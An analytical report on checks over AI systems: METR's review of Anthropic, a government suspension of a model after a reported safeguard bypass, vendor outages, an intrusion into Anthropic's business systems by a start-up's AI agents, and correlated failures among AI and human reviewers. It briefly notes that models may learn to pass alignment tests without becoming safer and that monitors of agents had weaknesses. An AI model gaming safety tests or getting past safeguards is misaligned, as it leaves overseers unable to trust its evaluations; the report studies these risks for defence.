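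METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

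Readers of the November assessment cannot repeat METR's review, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason if fast progress is itself dangerous, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

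METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the subjects it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers were in a better position with an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to that report's conclusions except where noted.

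### What independence requires

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems and software, requires reviewers to be independent in three ways. Technical independence means that the reviewers form their own view of the problem and did not build the system. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the review's budget.

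METR does fairly well on technical independence. Its staff did not build Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. But it worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, and its main benchmark was Anthropic's version of an outside index.

METR's managerial independence is weaker. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was suppressing a particular finding. But a reviewer with managerial independence would have decided for itself whether to continue the check, and would not have needed Anthropic's consent to publish its evidence.

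METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But access can create the same pressure as a fee, because METR needs it to continue this kind of work and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

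SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Gyges thinks that many such ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

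Gyges wrote in September, before the two November reports, whose criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that METR would approve whatever it was shown. The cancelled check supports the point about authority, which seems more important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can warn the public, but it cannot require Anthropic to delay a model or answer a question.

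Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three of IEEE 1012's requirements for independence and still share blind spots if they rely on the same AI model. If METR used Claude to analyse data about Claude's progress, an error Claude tends to make could affect both Anthropic's figures and METR's check of them. Nothing suggests that this happened, and METR could test for such errors by repeating the most important calculations with another developer's model or without AI.

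Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Until better methods exist, an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgement, which is hardest for readers to assess when the evidence is missing. However trustworthy METR may be, it has become a single trusted gatekeeper on this question for anyone outside Anthropic.

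### Access by invitation or by law

The wording of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security would still let developers decide when outsiders may test their models and what those outsiders may see. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

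Proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An evaluator backed by that power could do more than publish a warning.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change access the most, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be closer to Amodei's bank supervisors than METR is, because the law, not the company, would give them access. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give the developer a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. But a model can speed up research inside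 the company before the developer asks to release it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have less to hold a developer to.

Government testers currently depend on developers to invite them, much as METR does. Anthropic has promised them early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside them. A law could remove the company's control over that access, but it could not by itself provide testers who understand these systems and have no ties to the companies that build them. The government might also have its own interests, such as wanting a powerful model for its intelligence agencies.

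Government evaluators might see all the evidence and still publish little of it. Readers would then depend on the regulator's judgement, as they now depend on METR's. A second team with a different source of funding could examine the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. Readers would no longer have to rely on one evaluator's judgement, and competitors would learn nothing more about how Anthropic trains its models.

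## What happens when everything depends on one AI vendor?

If the company in the payment example buys its agent and its second model from the same developer, two of its four checks depend on that developer. A fault can stop the developer's service, or somebody with authority over the developer can order it to switch a model off. An attacker can also subvert the developer, so that the models keep answering but help the attacker.

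The company will notice an outage or a shutdown within minutes, because the agent returns errors and no payments go out. It may never notice subversion, because a subverted model's approval looks like any other. A second vendor helps with outages and shutdowns but makes subversion easier if used carelessly.

### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control order covering both models. Axios' *Scoop* describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.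 Its older models kept running.

The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

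On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, almost three weeks after the order.

Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models in the meantime, with some loss of accuracy. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome, whose software project was making solid progress with Fable 5, found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate. A company that used Fable 5 to review payments would have had a less visible problem, because the older model would have answered every request, but with a miss rate that the company might never have measured.

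### An outside check, or one official's veto?

The suspension was arguably an outside check that worked. Researchers at another company found a weakness within days of the release, and a government department had the power to act on it. According to Axios, an administration official said the government had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. An evaluator such as METR could only have published a warning. By the time the models returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, government researchers had tested it, and the company had promised officials earlier access to future models.

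The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay for that purpose could make sense even if Fable 5's safeguards were as good as Anthropic believed, because defenders need time to fix flaws that a new model makes easier to find.

The other reading is that one official stopped a widely used service without having to explain why. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chipmakers, usually about particular customers in China. It had never used one to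 cut off every foreign national from a product that had been free of export controls.

The government had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected it was singling the company out. An executive order earlier in June had made testing of advanced models voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that House members from both parties wrote on 18 June to demand the legal justification.

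The public evidence suggests that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was losing business while the order was in force, so it had a financial reason to reach this conclusion. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards is more persuasive because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, although Anthropic is also the source for that view. The government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to compare the two sides.

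Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to come from a statute and a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In the payment example, letting any one approver freeze a transfer makes sense because the company can release it the next day. Suspending a model for weeks is harder to undo, since customers cannot recover the lost time. One way to keep emergency responses fast is to let a single official stop a model for a few days, after which the order lapses unless a court or a second agency examines the evidence and renews it.

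### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. They were developed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. But Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stayed on servers in the United States, and only access to the model crossed the border. Under the concept of a "deemed export", showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even if both people are in the same American office.

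The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could also affect a developer's customers. A business that builds a controlled model into its internal tools or agents may have to stop them from sending it requests on behalf of foreign employees. The payment company, for example, might have had to block a French accounts clerk from using its agent, even if Anthropic had managed to keep the service open to Americans.

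Investors saw the suspension as a reason for businesses to buy from more than one vendor. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thought the risk of losing access gave open models a big advantage. If a company downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, no vendor can turn the model off remotely, but the company has to secure and update it itself.

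### Three services in one morning

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within 90 minutes of one another. The times below come from the providers' incident records, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Ticong's (2026) *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

| Service | Problems began (UTC) | Provider's explanation |
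|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:23 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | A routing error |

All three providers had restored service by 17:07, and Ticong calculates that their incidents overlapped for 93 minutes. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident.

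Three independent faults would rarely coincide. Suppose each of three services is down 1 per cent of the time, in outages that last three hours on average. If the outages are independent and equally likely at any hour, all three services will be down together about once in 114 years. But outages may cluster in working hours, when more people use the services and engineers change them. If they all fell in the busiest quarter of the week, a triple outage would happen about once in seven years. These rates are only illustrative, but the frequency of triple outages can depend heavily on timing, even without a shared supplier.

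Two of the services, Claude and Grok, did share a computing facility, because Anthropic rents capacity in the Memphis centre whose failure stopped Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic did not name any outside provider when it explained Claude's outage, and neither company has linked the two outages. According to the status pages, Claude's errors began about seven minutes before Grok's. A common cause is still possible, because parts of a computing centre can fail at different times and providers do not always notice problems immediately.

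Nobody has found a similar link to OpenAI. CircleID notes that many online services depend on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, and that their status pages showed no major incident at the time, though a shared dependency might not appear on any of those pages. A failure in Memphis plus an unrelated mistake at OpenAI is a plausible explanation. On the same assumptions as before, the chance that ChatGPT would start to fail during a three-and-a-half-hour outage elsewhere is between 1 and 5 per cent, so such a coincidence is unlikely on any given day but unremarkable over several years.

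A customer who used Grok as the backup for Claude would have lost both within minutes. The two come from rival developers, and the customer could not have told from the products that both might rely on the same building. A customer who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have done better, but only for about 80 minutes.

Even a working backup is useful only if the company has prepared it. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow, before any outage, to see whether employees can still finish the task. In the payment example, the backup model would need its own instructions and permission to read the supplier's messages. An engineer who arranges permissions in a hurry during an outage may grant too many.

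### Concentration and correlation

On 23 November 2026 the insurer Zurich and researchers at the University of St. Gallen released a study, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the study distinguishes two ways AI problems could spread. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same provider, such as one cloud company or one underlying model. Correlation risk comes from systems that respond or fail in similar ways, for instance because their developers used similar training data, even if the systems share no supplier.

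The Memphis facility is an example of concentration. The financial passages that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both misclassified are an example of correlation, since both models were running normally when they made the same mistakes. Moving the company's second model to another computing centre would reduce concentration without changing the model's answers. The company could reduce correlation by buying a model with different weaknesses, but one power cut could still stop both models if they ran in one place.

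Dependence on one vendor usually becomes visible when a shared component fails. Correlated errors can go unnoticed for months, because two models that agree on a wrong answer appear to confirm each other. These errors matter more once agents can act. A person may reject a wrong recommendation, but an agent with permission to change records or send money has already acted by the time anyone reads its output.

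Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of an AI failure that costs a million pounds. It expects to pay about 10 million pounds a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed 20 million pounds in fewer than one year in 500. If every company relies on the same model and they all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a billion pounds in the other. The average is the same, but premiums and reserves that are ample for independent failures could be too small to save the insurer from bankruptcy when all the companies fail at once. Covering companies in different industries does not help if they all use that model. *AI Resilience* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) warns that failures could spread through entire industries.

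The study rests on 50 interviews, conducted between July and September 2026 with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. It did not measure how often AI systems fail together or how much such failures cost. Most interviewees worked for Zurich, which sells insurance, so the interviews show more about what experienced people in one firm worry about than about how likely those problems are. The experiments on shared errors and the September outages are better evidence that both kinds of risk exist, though neither shows how large the losses might be.

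### An intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that the start-up's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

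Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information from its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the intruders had not obtained customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights. The company said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off the access the same day. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

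Anthropic thought Cathedral exaggerated what the intrusion meant for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

If Anthropic's account is right, separate compartments limited the damage. An intruder who could read a salary record could not automatically read a customer's conversation or alter Claude. At DigiNotar, one password opened every certificate server, even though the network was divided into 24 segments. But the Anthropic breach is weaker evidence about the barrier around the weights than about the barrier around the business systems, which failed. Even if Cathedral did not reach the weights, as Anthropic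 states, a more patient attacker might have. Such an attacker could learn from internal messages who has access to what, and whom to impersonate.

Abdullahi reports that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. A thief could not use these details to change the advice Claude gives the payment company, but might use them to write a convincing message that appears to come from Anthropic's sales staff.

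SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April, members of an online forum used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, without permission. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining that person's login details with information from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

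These people could use the model, but no one has reported that they could change it. To subvert the payment company's checks through the vendor, an attacker would have to do something like replace the weights or add a hidden instruction to approve a certain account. There is no evidence that an attacker did this in either incident, but the incidents show that a vendor's security depends partly on its own suppliers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone.

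### What a backup vendor protects

Security engineers distinguish availability from integrity. A payment system is available if it can make decisions when the company needs them, and it has integrity if it approves only the payments it should. A backup vendor improves availability almost automatically, but its effect on integrity depends on what the company lets it approve.

Suppose the company uses only models, without its payment rule or human approver. The first vendor's model misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the backup's misses 20 per cent. Each vendor is available 99 per cent of the time, and all outages and model mistakes are independent, which is a generous assumption. The table's last row adds a third vendor identical to the backup. The miss rates apply when every vendor is working, except where an outage is noted.

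| Arrangement | Available | Harmful requests approved | If a thief controls the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor alone | 99% | 5% | No backup |
| Backup decides only when the first vendor is down | 99.99% | 5%, or 20% during an outage | 5%, or 100% during an outage |
| Either vendor may approve | 99.99% | 24% | 100% |
| Both vendors must approve | 98.01% | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three vendors must approve | 99.97% | 5.6% | 24% |

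If either vendor can approve a request, the company almost always gets an answer, but it approves more harmful requests than it would with the weaker model alone. This is the "any one suffices" rule again, so a thief needs to fool or subvert only the easier of the two.

If both vendors' models must approve, the miss rate falls to 1 per cent, but an outage at either vendor stops all payments. The two-of-three rule keeps payments moving when one vendor is down. Here it approves slightly more harmful requests than the first vendor's model alone, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. But it is much better if a thief captures the first vendor. With that vendor as the only check, the thief would succeed every time, whereas under the two-of-three rule the thief also needs at least one of the other two models to miss the request, which happens 36 per cent of the time.

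Keeping the backup for emergencies is riskier than the average miss rate suggests. The average rises only from 5 to about 5.15 per cent because outages are rare, but a thief with a forged message ready could wait for news of an outage and send the message while the weaker model is in use. Some thieves could also cause the switch themselves, for example by flooding the connection to the first vendor with traffic.

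A similar switch can happen inside a single vendor's service. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, so the content of a message can affect which model processes it. A company that has tested only Fable 5 on forged invoices should test Opus 4.8 too.

Holding payments is the safer choice in a short outage. Holding a supplier's 200,000 pounds for an afternoon in September would have done the company little harm, but holding every payment for the almost three weeks of the June suspension would have damaged its business. The company therefore needs another way to decide on payments once an outage passes a set limit.

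While one vendor is unavailable, a second human approver could take the place of its model and decide together with the remaining one, with the approver ringing the supplier as usual. The company could still make small payments to accounts it has paid before under the fixed rule, which needs no AI vendor. Payments to new accounts would take longer, but a thief would gain nothing by waiting for the vendor to fail.

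## How can a common dependency be found and removed?

A company can find most common dependencies by listing what each check relies on and looking for entries that appear more than once. It can then test the checks on known cases. If two checks fail together more often than they would by chance, they may share a dependency that is missing from the list.

### Listing what each check relies on

The list should cover training data, model lineage (the base model a model is derived from), vendor, login system, tools, the evidence the check receives, the specification it applies, and who can switch it off or overrule it. The table covers these items for a careless version of the company in the payment example.

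| What the check relies on | Agent | Second model | Payment rule | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public web text | Public web text | None | Work experience |
| Model lineage | Base model A | Base model A | None | None |
| Vendor | Developer A | Developer A | Payment software firm | None |
| Login system | Company login | Company login | Company login | Company login |
| Tools | Supplier record | Supplier record | Supplier record | Supplier record, telephone |
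| Evidence | Supplier's message | Agent's summary | Agent's "verified" mark | Agent's "verified" mark |
| Specification | Payments policy | Payments policy | Payments policy | Payments policy |
| Who can overrule it | IT administrator | IT administrator | IT administrator, approver | Finance director |

Every row has a repeated entry, and all four checks share the login system, the supplier record and the payments policy. For each repeated entry, the company should ask what happens if it breaks and if a thief controls it. A broken login system is inconvenient but safe, because nobody can approve a payment, whereas a thief who controls the system can sign in as the approver.

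The dependency in the last row is easy to miss. The rule holds large transfers to new accounts, but the approver can release them, so a thief who bribes the approver also gets past the rule.

The company also has to trace entries back to their origin. Taking the supplier's telephone number from the signed contract is no improvement if the contract is a scanned file in a folder that the agent can edit.

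Ghanem groups what AI systems can share into six dimensions: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and context (such as instructions and search sources), method of verification, and basis for judgement. Two language models both verify by learned patterns, whereas a fixed rule or a proof does not. The basis for judgement may be a model's own expectations, a written specification, or the need that the specification was meant to capture.

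Ghanem's dimensions mainly explain why checks make the same mistakes. They do not separately cover login systems or the power to switch a check off, which matter at least as much when someone has stolen a password.

### The coincident-failure ratio

A list shows that two checks share something but not how much it matters. Ghanem proposes measuring this with the coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often two checks fail together with how often they would if they were independent. For a model that writes programs (the builder) and another that reviews them, it is:

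ratio = share of programs with a flaw that the reviewer misses / (builder's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently)

Suppose the builder makes a flaw in 10 per cent of its programs, and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws that somebody else has planted. If their errors were independent, 2 per cent of programs would contain a flaw that the reviewer missed. If the real figure is 5 per cent, the reviewer is missing half of the builder's flaws, compared with a fifth of other people's. The ratio of the real figure to the expected one is then 5 / 2, or 2.5.

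The planted flaws have to come from somewhere other than the builder. If the company measured the reviewer's ordinary miss rate on the builder's own flaws, the ratio would always be 1. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, which would raise the ratio even if the two models had nothing in common. The company can check this by giving both sets of flaws to an unrelated reviewer. If that reviewer also misses half of the builder's flaws, they are probably just hard to find.

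The estimate needs a large sample because it depends on the number of flaws, not the number of programs. The table shows how precise a measured ratio of 2.5 would be, assuming the cases are independent.

| Programs tested | Builder's flaws among them | Planted flaws | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 to 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| 3,500 | 350 | 700 | 2.1 to 3.0 |

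The company could not rule out independence with 100 programs, and with 1,000 it could do so but would not know the ratio precisely. If the builder made flaws in only 1 per cent of its programs, the company would need ten times as many for the same precision. Ghanem also recommends a separate estimate for each type of flaw, because a reviewer may be independent of the builder on one type but not on another. This multiplies the work again. Somebody must also find the flaws that the reviewer missed, or the company will undercount them.

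Software projects keep a record of such misses, because people eventually report the bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past code changes that had each introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change and missed the other half, which people found later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that the human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2 per cent of those they had missed.

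Overall, the AI reviewer caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs, and the AI and people together caught 82.1 per cent, so both missed 17.9 per cent. People missed half of the bugs and the AI missed 28.1 per cent, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 14 per cent (0.5 × 0.281). The actual figure is about 1.27 times that. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and the researchers chose it so that people had missed half of the bugs.

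That ratio is much lower than the ratio of about 10.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared 27 errors on financial passages, partly because its maximum is lower. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates, so its maximum is 2 for the human and AI reviewers and nearly 14 for the two models. Correlation is a fairer comparison, and it is about 0.17 for the human and AI reviewers and 0.75 for the two models, though the tasks were different.

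A pair of checks can have a ratio of 1 and still be unsafe. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the agent and the second model had a ratio of 6.8 over the usual mix. On well-made forgeries alone their ratio was 1, yet they let 16.8 per cent through, because each missed 41 per cent. The company needs to look at the joint miss rate for each type of request as well as the ratio.

It also has to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. In Yang's tests, the share of bugs that the best model caught rose from 47.7 to 71.9 per cent in five months. Some upgrades caught more bugs overall but missed bugs that the older model had caught, in up to 8.9 per cent of cases. Results from public test sets may not carry over to private code, since the same AI reviewers did up to 25.5 per cent worse on one large company's private code.

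### Comparing the remedies

Once the company knows what its checks share, it can replace or change one of them. Each remedy removes some dependencies and leaves others.

| Remedy | What it stops sharing with the agent | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model of different lineage | Base model, and usually the vendor | Common training data, or the same misleading message |
| A fixed rule | Learned habits of judgement | A case nobody wrote a rule for, or a thief who can edit the rule |
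| A formal proof | Programming mistakes in the part it covers | A wrong specification or false input |
| A call to a known number | The message and everything derived from it | A dishonest employee at the supplier, or a changed number |
| A human reviewer | Vendor and training procedure | The agent's verdict, if the reviewer sees it first |

A different brand is weak evidence that an AI model has a different lineage, and even models with different lineages often make similar errors. In Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different developers. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9.

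Asking the same model again is usually worse than asking a different one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings in its main test. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, no number of repeats could be worth more than 1.13 independent ratings.

Giving judges different evidence can help more than replacing them. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models read 3,241 programs written by other models and vote on whether each was correct. The majority vote was right 82.4 per cent of the time, while running a fifth of each program's tests gave the right answer 87.6 per cent of the time. In one case, four of the seven models rejected a correct program, one of them because of an error in its own derivation, while the tests gave the right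 answer.

The tests had an advantage. Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests, so a correct program could never fail the smaller set.

Shu also let the test result replace one of the judges' votes. This made the panel more accurate but had no clear effect on its number of effective votes. One vote can change a majority decision only when the judges split four to three, which happened for 16 per cent of the programs, so an average over all programs hid the benefit. When the test result replaced a vote on the winning side in those cases, the panel was right 85.6 per cent of the time, still less often than the tests alone. In the payment example, by contrast, a telephone call can stop a payment however the other checks vote.

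Separate evidence matters most when the shared evidence is misleading. In one of Yang's cases, every model accepted a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Using a model from another developer would not have helped. In the payment example, two unrelated models may both accept the same forged message, but the supplier reached by telephone has never seen it.

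Rules and proofs do not share the models' habits but, like the verified payment program, they cover only what somebody has specified.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates that panels of human labellers had about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel, though the estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable. The human reviewers in Yang's study were better than AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at noticing severe bugs. However, the independence of human reviewers depends on how the company organises the review.

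### When the reviewer sees the verdict first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

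Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

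The size of the effect varies. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI advice.

AI output can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one tended to focus on the parts of the code it commented on. They found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

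One possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 71 per cent of the findings that the AI had flagged. Those who had to answer first reported 65 per cent, and took no longer. When the AI was wrong on the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the first group was right 62 per cent of the time and the second group 66 per cent, but that gap could easily be chance.

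The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. After seeing its output, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, keeping nearly all their answers did not improve their overall accuracy.

A randomised trial with 70 doctors gives another reason not to assume that it is always better to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

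These results do not settle the matter for the payment company, because the doctors and the approver have different jobs. The doctors were trying to give the best answer with the AI's help, and following a more accurate adviser raises the average score. The approver's job is to catch the agent's mistakes, and an approver who follows the agent catches none. The radiologists' reluctance to change their answers is useful for that purpose. The company can keep both judgements and have its software hold the payment if either is a refusal.

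Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers influenced the AI. When the AI had received those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. This happened even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. The second model in the payment example should therefore not see the approver's notes either.

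It may be safer for checks to share warnings than verdicts. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with AI advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some of them saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but because they saw both, the effect of the rating cannot be separated from that of the accuracy figure.

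The approver's screen can enforce independence without relying on willpower. It can show an empty box instead of the new account number and a "confirm" button, so the approver has to ring the supplier and ask for the number. The approver then types it in, and the software compares it with the number on the payment.

The company can also slip fake requests into the approver's queue and count how many are approved. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If an agent makes mistakes and the approver never overrules it, the approver is not reviewing its work.

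### Improve a check or add one?

Two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss a share of harmful requests equal to p₁ × p₂ × ratio. Lowering the ratio from R to R′, with the miss rates unchanged, multiplies the joint misses by R′/R. Adding a third check multiplies them by m, the share of those joint misses that the third check also misses. Improving the existing check is therefore better when:

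R′/R < m

In the case of the builder and the reviewer, lowering the ratio from 2.5 to 1 would cut the share of programs with missed flaws from 5 to 2 per cent. To do better, a second reviewer would have to catch more than 60 per cent of the flaws that the first one missed. A second reviewer with the same habits as the first would miss half of the builder's flaws in general, and probably more of those that the first one missed, so at least 2.5 per cent of programs would still have missed flaws.

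For the payment company, the agent and a second model with the same weaknesses both miss 1.69 per cent of harmful requests. The company could replace the second model with a check that misses 5 per cent of every kind of request, or keep adding similar models:

| Design | Harmful requests missed by all | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar checks | 1.69% | 4.0% |
| Two independent checks | 0.25% | 4.0% |
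| Three similar checks | 0.69% | 5.9% |
| Four similar checks | 0.28% | 7.8% |
| Five similar checks | 0.12% | 9.6% |

The last column assumes that each check independently blocks 2 per cent of honest payments. It takes five similar checks to beat two independent ones, and the five block more than twice as many honest payments.

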